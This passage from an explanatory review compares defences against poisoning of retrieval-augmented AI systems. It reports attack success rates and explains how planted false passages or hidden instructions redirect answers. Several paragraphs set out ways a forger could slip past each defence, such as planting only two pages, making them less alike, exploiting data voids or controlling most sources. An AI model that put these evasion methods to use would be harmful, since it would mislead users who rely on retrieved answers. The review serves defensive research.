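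Planting one false passage among ten made two older models, Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B, give the attacker's answer 37–86% of the time. The RobustRAG defence reduced this to 0–15%. Xiang and colleagues could also prove that the answer would stay correct, whatever the one false passage said, for 69–71% of multiple-choice questions but only 26–38% of questions with short written answers. The guarantee disappears when half the passages are false.

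The method took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval. It rarely reduced accuracy on short questions when there was no attack, but scores for longer biographies fell by 1 to 15 points out of 100, probably because keywords leave out much of the information in the passages.

The protection also depends on having enough passages that address the question, so it is weakest in a data void. For short answers, a keyword had to appear in a fifth of the answers that contained information, or in three if a fifth was more than that. With ten such answers the threshold was two, but with five or fewer it was one, so a single false passage could get its keyword through.

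#### Using search rank

Three of the same researchers also worked on a successor that keeps the passages, *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025). A model answers from each document separately, and a second model finds pairs of answers that contradict each other. The system then keeps the largest set of documents without a contradiction, choosing the set with higher-ranked documents if two are equally large.

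They compared the methods using GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, one of which contained hidden instructions to the model. They report similar trends for false statements.

| Test and method | No attack | Top-ranked document altered | Bottom-ranked document altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| News questions, no defence | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| News questions, RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| News questions, ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |
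| Biographies, no defence | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Biographies, RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

The news figures are the share of correct answers, and the biography figures are an AI judge's scores out of 100. ReliabilityRAG kept nearly all the quality of the undefended system and resisted the attack about as well as RobustRAG or better. But the exact method must consider every possible set of documents, and each extra document doubles the number of sets. For 50 documents, Shen and colleagues instead took 20 samples of two documents each, favouring higher-ranked ones, and compared the answers.

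The two studies disagree about whether to trust search rankings. Shen and colleagues argue that a high rank is useful evidence because search engines have developed defenses against manipulation for more than two decades. Xiang and colleagues don't rely on rank because attackers can manipulate it. Both positions are reasonable for different queries, since a high rank is useful evidence for a popular query but weak evidence in a data void.

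The contradiction check has a related weakness. Shen and colleagues removed documents that didn't contain an answer before comparing the rest. For a question about the best hot-dog eater in technology journalism, that step would remove the genuine pages, because none mentions the subject. Germain's page would be the only one left, with nothing to contradict it. The formal guarantee also assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are false.

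#### Estimating which sources are reliable

Another approach gives more weight to sources with a good record. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, first gave every source an equal vote on a set of test questions. They then scored each source by how often it agreed with the winning answers, increased the weight of those that did well, and repeated the process until the weights settled.

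In one example, two unreliable sources gave November 2018 as the return date of a television series, and one reliable source gave the correct date, November 2017. An ordinary vote produced 2018, but the weighted vote produced 2017. In tests with nine sources, ordinary voting became much less accurate when more than four of them were mostly false, while the weighted system remained accurate.

Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a social media account by checking their claims against Google News. For one politician the estimate was 17.5%, compared with 16.5% from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The estimate for the social media account was less accurate, at 66% compared with 74% from a manual check, probably because fewer other sources had covered its recent posts.

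Checking every source can be expensive. With 1,000 sources, the system processed about 627,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per question, which cost almost 10 cents. Using only the four most reliable sources with relevant material reduced this to about 5,400 tokens and less than a tenth of a cent, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

Cross-checking fails if false sources dominate the test questions with the same false answers, so a forger who ran most of the sources and made them agree would gain the system's trust. Hwang and colleagues also warn that their method is hard to apply to specialised subjects, and that someone could hack an account with a good record. Authority scores based on links between sites have a similar problem. Luo and colleagues point out that someone who edits a page on a respected site benefits from that site's reputation.

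#### Removing documents that agree too closely

Agreement between documents can be a warning, though most of these methods treat it as a good sign. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *GuardRAG* that, in 896 of 900 cases, false documents planted to support the same answer were closer in meaning to each other than to genuine documents. Their system retrieves ten documents instead of five, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by similarity. It then discards the most suspicious group of three or more, treating a group as more suspicious if it is large, closely matched and relevant to the question.

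With five planted documents per question, attacks succeeded on average 0.8–16.2% of the time, depending on the type of attack and the set of questions. The system wrongly removed 0–10% of the genuine documents and needed no extra calls to the language model that writes the answer. But a forger could try to evade it by planting fewer pages, since it never removes a group of two, or by making the pages less alike. It might also discard several honest news reports of the same official announcement, because close agreement suggests a common origin but not whether that origin is reliable.

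A defence can also look successful because the system stops giving useful answers. *PRA-RAG* (2026) is designed to minimise successful attacks while keeping accuracy above a level the user chooses. It combines the retrieved passages in a way that limits how far false ones can shift the overall meaning, and calculates an upper bound on that shift.

Most of these methods filter or combine material the system has already retrieved, although Hwang and colleagues' method also chooses which sources to retrieve from. None of them involves contacting an institution to check a claim. Even the proven guarantees cover only one round of retrieval, whereas a research agent's later searches depend on what it has already read. Luo and colleagues list extending the guarantees to such searches as an unsolved problem.
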